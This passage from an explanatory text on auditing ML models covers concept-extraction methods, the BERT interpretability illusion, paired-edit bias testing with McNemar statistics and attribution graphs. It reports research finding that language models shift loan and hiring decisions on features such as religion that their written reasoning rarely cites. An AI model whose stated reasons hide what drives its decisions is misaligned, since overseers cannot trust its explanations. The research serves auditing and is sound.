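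CRAFT, a later method, uses crops instead of segments and factorises their activations instead of clustering them. It approximates each crop's activations as a sum of a few shared patterns with non-negative weights. Suppose that in a layer with three units, stripes produce activations of (4, 0, 2) and grass produces (0, 3, 1). A crop with activations (4, 3, 3) is then one part stripes and one part grass. Clustering around the same two patterns would assign the crop only to stripes, the nearer pattern. CRAFT then scores each concept by how much the output varies when the concept's weight changes. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) shows that clustering and factorisation are both forms of *dictionary learning*, which describes data as combinations of elements from a shared list. It also shows that the scoring step is ordinary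 attribution with concepts in place of pixels, so the choices that affect SHAP scores affect concept scores too.

### Using the network's own units

Concept relevance propagation starts from the network's existing units. *From attribution maps to human-understandable explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method to show both where the relevant parts of an image are and what concepts they represent. It runs layer-wise relevance propagation backward to a chosen layer, keeps the relevance of one unit or channel, sets the rest to zero and continues to the pixels. This gives each unit its own heatmap and a score for how much of the output passed through it. A person then names the unit by looking at the images that activate it most strongly.

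These scores don't depend on position. A channel that responds only to watermarks, for example, can receive 60% of the relevance in every photo, whichever corner the watermark is in.

An extension uses the scores to find *prototypes*, real examples that represent the typical ways a model reaches a prediction. It lists each training image's concept scores, groups similar lists within a class and takes the image nearest the centre of each group as a prototype. Suppose one prototype for horses has 80% of its relevance on the horse, 15% on hurdles and 5% on a copyright tag, and another has 25%, 5% and 70%. A new photo with 30%, 5% and 65% is about 7 percentage points from the second prototype, so the model probably handled it like the other tagged photos. A photo with 20%, 75% and 5% is about 85 points from the nearer prototype. This atypical prediction is worth inspecting by hand, since it may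 come from a strategy too rare to have a prototype.

Single units are often hard to name because many respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list. If *a* is the vector of activations, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the directions and *α*₁, *α*₂ and so on are their weights, training minimises

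½‖*a* − Σ *αⱼdⱼ*‖² + *λ* Σ |*αⱼ*|.

The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises large or numerous weights, with *λ* setting the balance. Suppose two units both have an activation of 3. The autoencoder could use one direction for each unit, with weights of 3 and 3, or a single diagonal direction with a weight of about 4.2. Both options reconstruct the activations exactly, but the diagonal has a lower total weight, so its penalty is smaller.

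The result is a dictionary of candidate concepts, which researchers also use to build attribution graphs for language models. The formula does not select for directions that affect the model's output or that a person can name, so the auditor has to check each direction for both properties.

### Defining concepts in the input

Several recent methods define concepts in the input instead of inside the network. Hinns and Martens's Segment Attribution Tables use a segmentation model to find named regions such as "eyes" or "watermark" in each image. The method scores each region by the average heatmap score of its pixels, ignoring sign, and ranks the regions within each image. The tables combine results by name, so a watermark counts as one feature wherever it appears.

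Hinns and Martens tested this on networks that distinguish horses from zebras, after adding a watermark in a random corner of some zebra training photos. They computed the tables on a fully watermarked test set, with 12 possible regions.

| Zebra training photos with a watermark | Average rank of the watermark |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 |
| 10% | 9.7 |
| 15% | 5.0 |
| 20% | 3.9 |
| 25% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.9 |

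The watermark stood out from 15% onward. At 25%, accuracy on test images with and without watermarks still differed by only 3.6 percentage points, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy could have missed it. But Hinns and Martens had put "watermark" on the list of regions to look for. The experiment also varied how common the watermark was in the training data, not the audit data, so it doesn't show whether the tables would reveal a watermark that appeared in only a few audited photos.

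A concept's average rank depends on whether the average includes images where the segmentation model didn't find the concept. In 100 photos of Chihuahuas, the segmentation model found teeth in 26, and their average rank in those photos was 2.7. Including the other 74 photos, with teeth ranked last in each, changed the average to 7.8. The first average is better for finding rare dependences, and the second gives a better overview of the class.

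In *Global Properties from Local Explanations with Concept Explanation Clusters*, Haedecke, Akila and von Rüden (2026) group cases from tables and text that are similar in both their important features and their input data. Including the input data should help to separate cases whose importance scores look alike for different reasons. They report finding frequent and rare decision patterns. In Haedecke's dissertation on the same method, *Linking Local and Global Explanations for a Human-Centered Model Understanding* (2026), some groups of texts centred on a particular product, with subgroups for different aspects of it. Outlying groups and misclassified cases helped to reveal the models' weaknesses.

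*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, October 2026) applies the sparse formula above to the input itself. Its method, DictXAI, rewrites an image or signal as a combination of elements from a dictionary chosen in advance, then divides the prediction among those elements. One way to score an element is to subtract it from the input and record how much the output falls. Whatever the dictionary can't reproduce becomes an extra element, so the model still receives the original input and its prediction doesn't change.

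Because the dictionary doesn't come from the model, an auditor can compare two very different models in the same terms. But dictionaries differ in how accurately they reproduce the data and how easy their elements are to interpret. On handwritten digits, 800 elements learned from the data reproduced test images with a mean squared error of 0.017. About 10,000 mathematically defined edge patterns reproduced them less accurately, with an error of 0.032, but each pattern had a known angle, size and position. Schnake and colleagues also explained predictions from heart recordings using waveforms, and from mass spectrometry using the spectra of individual microbes. For photographs, an edge at one angle and position is still far from a concept like "watermark", and some of the prediction may depend on the leftover element, which has no meaning of its own.

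### Names that change with the dataset

Naming a unit from its strongest examples can be badly misleading, because those examples may suggest a different concept in each dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the final layer of BERT, an early language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers, or neurons. The sentences from the question site Quora that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. The top examples from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates. Those from novels described characters handling objects, such as taking a business card from a pocket.

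Bolukbasi and colleagues then repeated this for 25 randomly chosen neurons, using four datasets with about 625,000 sentences in total. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. They agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples and 14% of the random sets. But the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four datasets.

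Random directions in the layer, which combine all 768 numbers in arbitrary proportions, produced patterns among their top examples 82% of the time. A clear theme is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a special role in the model.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. Each dataset occupies its own region of the model's internal space, so the top examples from different datasets come from different regions. Similar sentences also lie close together in that space, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to share a theme. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others.

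Some directions did have a stable meaning. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed the word becoming steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation increased, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four datasets, still far more than chance would produce across all four. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. An auditor should also read examples from the middle of a neuron's range, since the ten with the highest activations may be outliers.

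*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results are less vulnerable to the illusion, partly because it studies neurons that predict one particular next word and its top examples come from at least two parts of a varied text collection. Requiring only two parts is a weak safeguard, and the paper accepts that the illusion could still occur.

### Concepts that are present but unused

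Even a correctly named concept may not affect the output, as colour didn't in the bar experiment. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this point about models that score concepts and then add up the scores using fixed weights. If stripes have a value of 0.9 and a weight of 0.1, they contribute 0.09 to the class score. Hooves with a value of 0.3 and a weight of 2 contribute 0.6, although the model detects them less strongly.

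For other networks, an auditor can erase a concept from the activations and see whether the prediction changes. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) do this for combinations of concepts in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. For each image, they look for the smallest sets that preserve the prediction when everything else is erased, and the smallest sets whose erasure changes it. For some ship photos, "harbour" alone preserved the prediction, which suggests that the model can recognise a ship from its surroundings. They also counted how often each set occurred across many images, and found that a few short sets explained most of the images.

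These counts are closer to prevalence than a TCAV score is, but they depend on erasing one concept without disturbing the others, which Canizales and colleagues acknowledge doesn't always happen. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, account for links between concepts by specifying which concepts cause which. For cases where a concept and a given output were both absent, they then estimate how likely it is that adding the concept would have produced the output. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how accurate the assumed causal links are.

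Changing a network's internals to test what it depends on can hide real dependencies or suggest false ones. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), removing a component of a language model sometimes has little effect because another, normally dormant component takes over, so the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model didn't use the removed one. The paper also shows that changing the activations along an arbitrary set of directions can alter the output even though the model doesn't normally use those directions for the task.

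### Whether concepts help people predict a model

Schrouff and colleagues tested how useful concept explanations are in practice with 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners. Participants looked at 40 images and guessed whether a network would label each one a zebra. All participants received basic facts about the network, including its accuracy. One group received nothing else, the second also saw how important concepts such as "striped" and "horse shape" were across the whole class, and the third saw these global scores plus the concept scores for each image.

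| Explanations shown | Participants | Accuracy at predicting the model | Accuracy on images the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Global | 28 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Global and per-example | 23 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Global explanations alone did not help and may have hurt slightly. Adding per-example explanations clearly helped, and participants who saw both also agreed with each other much more. Some reported using the global scores to decide how much weight to give each concept in an individual image.

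The task favoured per-example explanations, as Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge, because its questions were about single images, many of them edge cases such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey. A fairer test of global explanations would use questions about how often the network makes a certain kind of mistake. The per-example scores may also have revealed some answers, since they come from the network's output for the image in question. For the zebra-donkey cross, which the network did not label a zebra, every concept scored zero. On the 11 images the network got wrong, which matter most for finding faults, the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

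## Testing a suspected dependence by editing inputs across the dataset

A cluster of heatmaps or a concept score can lead an auditor to suspect, for example, that a loan model favours applicants of certain religions. To test this, the auditor draws a random sample of inputs, makes two versions of each that differ only in the suspected feature, runs the model on both and counts the outputs that change. Removing the copyright tag from one horse photo showed that a dependence existed. Repeating an edit across a sample also shows how common and how large the dependence is.

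For yes-or-no decisions, let *n* be the number of pairs, *b* the number in which the model approves only the version with the feature, and *c* the number in which it approves only the version without it. Then

net effect = (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and

share of decisions that change = (*b* + *c*)/*n*.

Suppose an auditor tests 2,500 loan applications, and 220 decisions flip in favour of the feature while 130 flip against it. The net effect is 90/2,500, or 3.6 percentage points. But 350 decisions changed, or 14% of the sample, and most of these changes cancel in the average.

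### Probes find information, edits test its use

A *linear probe* is a simple model that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input from a network's internal activations. If *a* is the vector of activations in one layer, the probe predicts *w* · *a* + *k*, where *w* and *k* are the weights and constant that best fit the training data. TCAV trains a linear probe to find a concept's direction.

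Unlike a probe, which shows only that the information is present, a paired test shows whether it affects the output. If the hypothetical lender deleted its postcode rule but kept an internal signal for postcode status, a probe would still read the signal correctly for every applicant, but the paired test would find no changes in output.

Probes can also mislead about what information is present. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a probe may detect something that only correlates with the property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech, and a flexible enough probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise.

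Even an accurate probe may point in a direction that the network doesn't use. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), probes fitted by ordinary least squares predicted their targets, but intervening along their directions did not have the effects expected if the network used those directions. Probes fitted with a penalty on large weights were largely faithful when the researchers chose the penalty's strength by intervening on the network. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes two networks with informative probes. In one, editing the activations along the probe's direction worked as intended. In the other, editing along a single direction or a group of directions did not have a selective effect, because the information was entangled with the network's general abilities.

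Researchers can combine the two approaches by using a probe to remove or alter a property inside the network and then measuring how the predictions change. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) calls this causal probing. Editing the input, by contrast, requires no access to the network's internals, and the auditor can check what changed by looking at the edited input.

### An automated search

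Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automate the whole process for language models that make yes-or-no decisions. They look for features that shift a model's decisions but that the model doesn't cite in its written reasoning. They call these features biases, whether or not it would be legitimate to use them. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sort the inputs into ten clusters of similar texts and take three from each.
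2. Show these 30 inputs to a language model and ask which concepts might influence the decision. This model doesn't see any of the tested model's answers.
3. For each concept, have a language model write two versions of each input, one with the concept and one without it. Another model rates a sample of the pairs, and the concept is dropped if fewer than 75% of them isolate it well.
4. Run the tested model on the original inputs, and drop any concept that it cites as a reason in more than 30% of its answers.
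5. Run the tested model on both versions of 20 inputs per cluster, and double that number at each later stage. Drop a concept if the model cites it in more than 30% of the cases where the decision flips, and test the rest for statistical significance.

The table shows how many concepts survived when Arcuschin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on loan applications.

| Stage | Concepts left |
|---|---|
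| Proposed from the 30 inputs | 256 |
| Duplicates removed | 191 |
| Poorly isolated concepts removed | 152 |
| Concepts the model routinely cites removed | 84 |
| Concepts it cites when decisions flip removed | 25 |
| Statistically significant | 3 |

An auditor who wants to know everything a model depends on should leave out the two filters for cited concepts, because they remove some of the largest effects. In the hiring task, giving a candidate an address in the employer's city rather than in a distant country raised acceptance by 20 points, but the pipeline dropped this concept because the model discussed location openly.

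### Testing whether the flips are lopsided

Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs where both versions get the same decision. If the feature has no net effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

*χ*² = (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*).

In the invented example, the statistic is 90²/350, or about 23.1. Chance alone would produce a value this large less than twice in a million tests. The same net effect would be much weaker evidence if it came from 1,045 flips one way and 955 the other. The statistic would be 90²/2,000, or about 4.1, which chance alone would exceed about 4% of the time.

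An auditor who tests many concepts will get some significant results by chance. With the usual threshold of 0.05, testing 100 concepts that have no effect produces five false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 100 tests the threshold becomes 0.0005, which requires a chi-squared of at least 12.1. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across all 100 tests to at most 5%.

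Checking the results at every stage also creates extra chances for a false alarm. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore use O'Brien–Fleming stopping, which demands much stronger evidence early on. If *t* is the share of the available inputs tested so far, a concept passes when its *p*-value is below

2 × (1 − Φ(*z*/√*t*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is the cutoff for a single final test, 3.48 in this example. For McNemar's test, this amounts to dividing the required chi-squared of 12.1 by *t*. The next table applies the rule to the invented example, assuming that flips accumulate at a steady rate.

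| Pairs tested | Flips for and against | Chi-squared | Needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 44 and 26 | 4.6 | 60.6 |
| 1,250 | 110 and 65 | 11.6 | 24.2 |
| 2,000 | 176 and 104 | 18.5 | 15.1 |
| 2,500 | 220 and 130 | 23.1 | 12.1 |

The auditor could stop after 2,000 pairs. An auditor who applied the ordinary 0.05 threshold at each stage would have declared a finding after 500, because 4.6 exceeds the usual cutoff of 3.84. The pipeline also abandons a concept once at least 25 decisions have flipped and the concept has less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. Together, the two stopping rules cut the study's cost by about a third, to roughly $5,000.

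### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven language models from 2025 on three tasks: hiring (1,336 CVs), loan approval (2,500 applications) and university admissions (1,500 applications). The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. They found 52 biases, with net effects between 1.5 and 6.0 points and an average of 3.4. Some of these biases involved the same concept. For example, changing a candidate's pronouns and changing their first name both signal gender. Every gender effect favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect favoured the minority group. They also found effects that researchers had not looked for in earlier studies of these tasks, including a preference for formal writing in loan applications.

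In one of the clearest results, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from the majority religion, across 2,500 applications. The *p*-value was about 9 in 10 million, which implies that roughly 350 decisions flipped, much as in the invented example. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the answers where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications that differed by a single sentence about religion, the model treated the applicant's debt as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

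Only 35 of the 52 effects had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, which seems to contradict the significance tests. This is probably because the formula for these intervals treats the two sets of decisions as coming from separate groups of applicants. In the invented example, ignoring the pairing could widen the margin of error from 1.5 points to 2.8.

Arcuschin and colleagues suggest reading their effect sizes as lower bounds because their strict tests exclude borderline results. It is reasonable to read the number of biases found as a lower bound, but strict testing tends to exaggerate the effect sizes, because an effect is more likely to pass when chance has inflated its estimate. An auditor can correct for this by using new inputs to remeasure the effects that passed.

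A concept that fails the test may still have an effect, because with 1,000 to 2,000 pairs the pipeline can reliably detect only effects of about 4 to 5 points or more. Arcuschin and colleagues rewrote the edits for nine hiring concepts three times and tested them on Gemma 3 12B with its randomness turned off. The direction of each effect stayed the same, and its size typically varied by less than a point. But the five concepts that earlier runs had not flagged raised acceptance by an average of 2.0 points, more than the 1.6-point average for the four that earlier runs on other models had flagged.

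Opposite biases can also cancel when scores are averaged across models. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests 24 models for bias in how they handle requests that would shift power, computes (*b* − *c*)/(*b* + *c*) for each model. The invented example would score 0.26. If another model scored −0.26, the average would be zero, so *PowerBench* also averages the absolute values of the scores. An auditor who does this has to allow for chance, since a model with no bias and only ten flips will have an absolute score of about 0.25 on average.

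### How many flips are noise

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same application can get different decisions on different runs. Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version of an input once, with this randomness turned on, and 5% to 20% of the decisions flipped. Some of those decisions would probably have flipped without any edit.

The 350 flips in the invented example could come from two different models. One model always makes the same decision when an identical application is rerun, so the feature determines the outcome for all 350 applicants, helping 220 and hurting 130. The other model is inconsistent about 688 borderline applicants, and the feature raises each one's chance of approval from 43.5% to 56.5%, so it hurts nobody. Running each version once would again give about 220 flips one way and 130 the other, but rerunning identical applications would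 flip about 338 decisions.

McNemar's test can't distinguish these cases, because the net effect and the chi-squared statistic are the same in both. An auditor therefore has to rerun identical inputs before interpreting the 14% as prevalence. Several runs of each version are better than two, because they let the auditor estimate how much the feature changes each applicant's chance of approval. Alternatively, the auditor can use the same random draws for both versions.

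Reruns still don't show how the model responds to harmless changes in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The gender edits alone would have made the model seem unusually sensitive to gender.

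In a second study, Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of edit on two Llama models that had to decide what care a patient needed. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had a larger effect than rerunning the same prompt, but 12 of those 14 effects could not be distinguished from the effect of a paraphrase. The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit does, because changing more text can flip more answers. On one question, paraphrases that changed 5% of the text flipped 6% of answers, while those that changed 60% flipped 14%.

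This comparison can be too strict. A paraphrase may alter the meaning slightly, which raises the number of flips that the real edit has to exceed. The second study also used only 100 patient descriptions. Counting flips misses changes that don't cross the decision boundary, such as a drop in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%. When Yang and colleagues changed professional biographies from male to female, the model Qwen3-32B shifted consistently toward "nurse" and away from "professor". But this flipped only 0.7% more answers than paraphrasing did, because the model was usually very confident.

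Harmless rewording distorts the net effect less than the flip rate, because it should flip as many decisions one way as the other. The net effect can still be misleading if one version is consistently better written.

### When the edit changes something else

A paired test measures the effect of the whole edit, including any accidental changes. Arcuschin and colleagues' automated check rejected 235 of 556 concepts (42%), usually for this reason. For example, to test whether a model prefers longer CVs, the editing model shortened some by deleting achievements and job details, so preferring the longer version could have been a sensible response to better evidence. To test school prestige, it sometimes replaced a community college with Harvard and also upgraded a two-year degree to a bachelor's degree.

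Some flawed pairs pass the check. In the published example of the preference for formal writing, the casual applicant wants a loan for a nice holiday to relax and have a great time, while the formal applicant wants it for a much-needed holiday with family, so the two requests differ in content as well as formality. A concept can also pass even if up to a quarter of its sampled pairs fail to isolate it. In a test of 2,500 pairs, a quarter would be 625, and accidental changes in those pairs would account for the entire 3.6 points if they shifted a net 90 decisions.

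Auditors can try related edits to investigate what an edit really changed. QwQ-32B favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, which could reflect a preference for languages or for an ethnic group. Arcuschin and colleagues tested four other models with Spanish, French, German and Mandarin. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, French and German had almost no effect, and Mandarin's effect varied between models. This suggests that ethnicity plays some part. However, each test used only 200 pairs, none of the effects passed the full procedure, and the follow-up did not include QwQ-32B.

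Sometimes a feature can't be changed alone. Making a person in a photo look older may require grey hair and wrinkles, and the auditor has to decide whether these belong to the edit. In the causal framework of Bjøru and colleagues, changing one concept also changes its consequences, so the audit measures a different effect than it would if the edit held everything else fixed.

### Unrealistic inputs and missing combinations

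Edits can also create inputs that would rarely or never occur, the same problem that distorts SHAP scores at unrealistic combinations of features. One of Arcuschin and colleagues' edited applications came from someone with a Hispanic name and a Hindu affiliation. Another came from a janitor with an income of $156,564, though that job and income were already paired in the synthetic data. Claude Sonnet 4 treated the income as a sign of possible fraud when the janitor was white and as a strength when the janitor was African American. This is a real difference in treatment, but it may not represent how the model handles ordinary applications. Repeating the analysis on only the plausible pairs would show whether the effect depends on the implausible ones.

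Testing one feature at a time can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a hiring model marks down candidates who have both a career break and a foreign degree, but not those with only one of these. If nobody in the sample has a foreign degree, adding or removing a career break won't change the model's output. To find the dependence, the auditor needs four versions of each CV, with both features, only the career break, only the foreign degree, and neither.

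| | No career break | Career break |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic degree | 60% accepted | 60% accepted |
| Foreign degree | 60% accepted | 40% accepted |

The effect of a career break is zero in the first row and −20 points in the second, and the interaction is the difference between these effects. Testing every pair among 100 concepts would take 4,950 experiments and lower the Bonferroni threshold to about 0.00001, so in practice auditors have to choose which combinations to test. Arcuschin and colleagues used a single software engineering job in their hiring task, so they could not tell whether the models' preference for women would extend to other jobs.

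A paired test also can't find a dependence that nobody proposed. If a feature appears in 1% of inputs, a random sample of 30 has a 74% chance of missing it, and a language model may not suggest the feature even when the sample includes it. When Arcuschin and colleagues ran the loan search five times on Gemma 3 12B, it found a gender effect every time, effects of English proficiency and formal tone four times, and an effect of minority ethnicity only twice.

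Per-example explanations can help fill this gap because they come from the model's own predictions. For example, a cluster of heatmaps revealed that a network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding around the photo, which few people would have guessed. The pipeline also accepts concepts proposed by people, so an auditor can add suspicions from heatmaps or concept scores and test them in the same way.

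### Features that vary by degree

Many features can take more than two values, so the result of a test depends on which two the auditor compares. If an auditor changes every applicant's debt from £2,000 to £8,000, none of the hypothetical lender's decisions will change, even though the lender refuses better-off applicants who owe more than £10,000.

Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, change a property in small steps and record the model's output at each one. For images, they use an editing model that follows written instructions, such as "change the fur color to black", and has a setting for how strongly to apply them. Their score, the expected property gradient magnitude, is

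the average, over all the steps, of |the slope of the output at that step|.

For a property with only two values, this is the absolute difference between the two outputs.

Their example of why the intermediate steps matter is a network that judges whether a person is young or old. As a young person's hair turns from brown to grey, the network may increasingly predict "old", but it may return to "young" when the hair is completely white, because some young people bleach their hair. If the probability of "old" at five steps from brown to white is 0.10, 0.50, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.15, comparing only brown with white gives a difference of 0.05, while the average absolute change between neighbouring steps is 0.34.

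Random noise can also produce large changes between steps. Penzel and Denzler therefore shuffle the order of the outputs 10,000 times and compare the score for the real order with the scores for the shuffled orders. A smooth response changes much less between steps in its real order than in a random one, so the test can detect a pattern even if the output ends where it began.

One test of the method used three networks that tell cats from dogs. One was trained on ordinary photos, one only on dark cats and light dogs, and one only on light cats and dark dogs. Gradually darkening a dog's fur in one photo changed the predictions of both biased networks, while the ordinary network always predicted "dog". The scores for this photo were less informative because they were nearly the same, at about 0.011 for the biased networks and 0.010 for the ordinary one. Changes to the background had scores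 below 0.001 but were still statistically significant, so significance here doesn't mean that an effect is large.

Penzel and Denzler trained some networks on data in which half of the photos of harmless moles contained coloured patches. They then gradually blended such patches into photos of melanoma, a skin cancer. For one type of network, the patches had a score of 0.0053 after training with patches and 0.0006 after training without them. On average, adding patches made the network trained with them classify the cancers as harmless.

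These experiments measure the effect on one image or a small set of images, so an auditor who wants a global result has to repeat the edits on a random sample. Plotting the output at each step is more useful than reporting the score alone, because the score doesn't show whether the output rises or falls, or where it changes. The auditor also has to inspect the edited images, because a failed edit could make a model look insensitive to a feature that never changed. The editing model failed on some background changes even after Penzel and Denzler tried several settings.

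## From single prompts to general claims about a language model

A loan model takes a fixed set of facts and returns one of two decisions, so an auditor can edit one fact and count the decisions that flip. A chatbot can take and produce any text, so the auditor has to decide which conversations make up the audit population and which property of a reply counts as a change. The auditor also has no fixed list of features to test, because the reply might depend on a word, a tone or a hint about who is writing. Many explanations of language models are themselves text, which can be fluent but false and which an auditor can't average like SHAP scores.

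A language model also writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and some of the most detailed explanations cover the choice of a single token.

### Tracing one token

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs, which map the steps between a prompt and one output token. The language models they studied, built by the AI company Anthropic, contain attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position. Building a graph takes six steps:

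1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs using millions of *internal features*, of which only a few are active at once. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations in a similar way, but a transcoder imitates what the layer computes.
2. Run the original model on one prompt, and freeze its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others.
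3. Add an error term wherever the transcoder failed to reproduce the MLPs, so that the substitute model gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each active internal feature contributes to later ones and to the output token.
5. Delete the parts with little influence. The default setting removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
6. Group internal features with similar roles by hand, and test the resulting account by changing those features in the original model.

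The contribution in step 4 is

contribution of *s* to *t* = (activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*).

The contributions to *t* add up to its total input. For example, if *t* is a "say Austin" feature, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to *t* contributes 2. A "capital" feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 1.2, so the total input is 3.2.

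In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". They then suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step on this prompt, because the answer came from the original model, not the substitute.

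The graph is local to one prompt. Its error terms and attention patterns come from that prompt, and it normally includes only the internal features that are active there. A feature's contribution also depends on its activation, so the "Texas" feature contributes nothing on a prompt that doesn't activate it.

Freezing attention can remove the most interesting part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active on the correct option, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention.

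### How the researchers chose their cases

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They drew their published examples from these successes, and call the examples existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample". They tried to choose each case before running follow-up interventions, which makes the interventions a fairer test of each mechanism but doesn't make the cases representative.

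A low success rate makes prevalence very hard to estimate, even from a random sample. Suppose an auditor traces 100 random prompts, understands 25 of the graphs and finds a certain mechanism in 20 of those. The model might use the mechanism on all of the other 75 prompts or on none of them, so its share of the sample could be anywhere from 20% to 95%. Reporting 80% (20 of 25) would assume that prompts with readable graphs are typical, which is doubtful because the method fails more often when attention performs the important computation.

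The same problem arises when a mechanism appears for some prompts but not others. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model often picked a rhyming word before writing the line that ended with it, but they saw features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other poems, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word. They also say that finding no problem in a set of graphs would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

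### Global weights and interference

Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections that don't depend on the prompt. Each internal feature reads from one direction in the model's internal space and writes to others. For paths that bypass attention, the weight between two features is the same for every input:

global weight from *s* to *t* = (the sum of the directions that *s* writes between the two layers) · (the direction that *t* reads).

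These weights are hard to interpret because of *interference*. Millions of internal features share a space with far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap and almost every pair has some connection. Two features that are never active on the same text can have a large weight between them that never affects an output. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many had no clear relation to games.

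They reduced the interference by taking into account how often features are active together:

adjusted weight = global weight × (the average of *aₛaₜ*) / (the average of *aₜ*),

where *aₛ* and *aₜ* are the two activations and the averages run over a large sample of text. The fraction is the typical activation of *s* when *t* is active. The table applies the formula to three invented connections.

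| Connection | Global weight | Typical activation of *s* when *t* is active | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The features occur in unrelated texts | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The features often occur together | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| *s* always prevents *t* from activating | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The adjustment correctly removes the first connection, but it also removes the third, which may matter a lot. Lindsey and colleagues found such a connection in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. The adjusted weights made the game feature's connections much easier to interpret. But Ameisen and colleagues note that these weights depend heavily on which features occur together, and some connections with tiny global weights ranked near the top.

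Global weights worked best for arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the internal features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed into features for answers ending in 5. This is close to a global audit, because the population of inputs is explicit and the researchers could check all of it. Their earlier labels, based on examples of ordinary text, contained many mistakes. For instance, they had mistaken the "6 plus 9" feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5.

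Global weights describe the transcoder, which may compute the same outputs differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in the original model and in the substitute built for a prompt. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew substantially over further layers.

### Combining graphs from several prompts

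An auditor can also reach a general claim by comparing graphs across prompts, but counting how often a single internal feature recurs can understate how general a mechanism is. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during". No internal feature was active on all twelve, because the transcoder had split the job of producing this word among many specialised features. An auditor therefore has to group features before counting them.

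Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group a model's internal features by how they respond to related prompts. A language model writes four or five variations of the original prompt, called probes, that keep its structure but change its content. Fixed rules then assign each feature a role based on the words where it is most active. One feature was most active on "is" in the Dallas prompt, which suggested that it detected that word. Across the probes, it was most active on "is", "the" or "as", always just before "capital", so the rules labelled it as promoting the word "capital".

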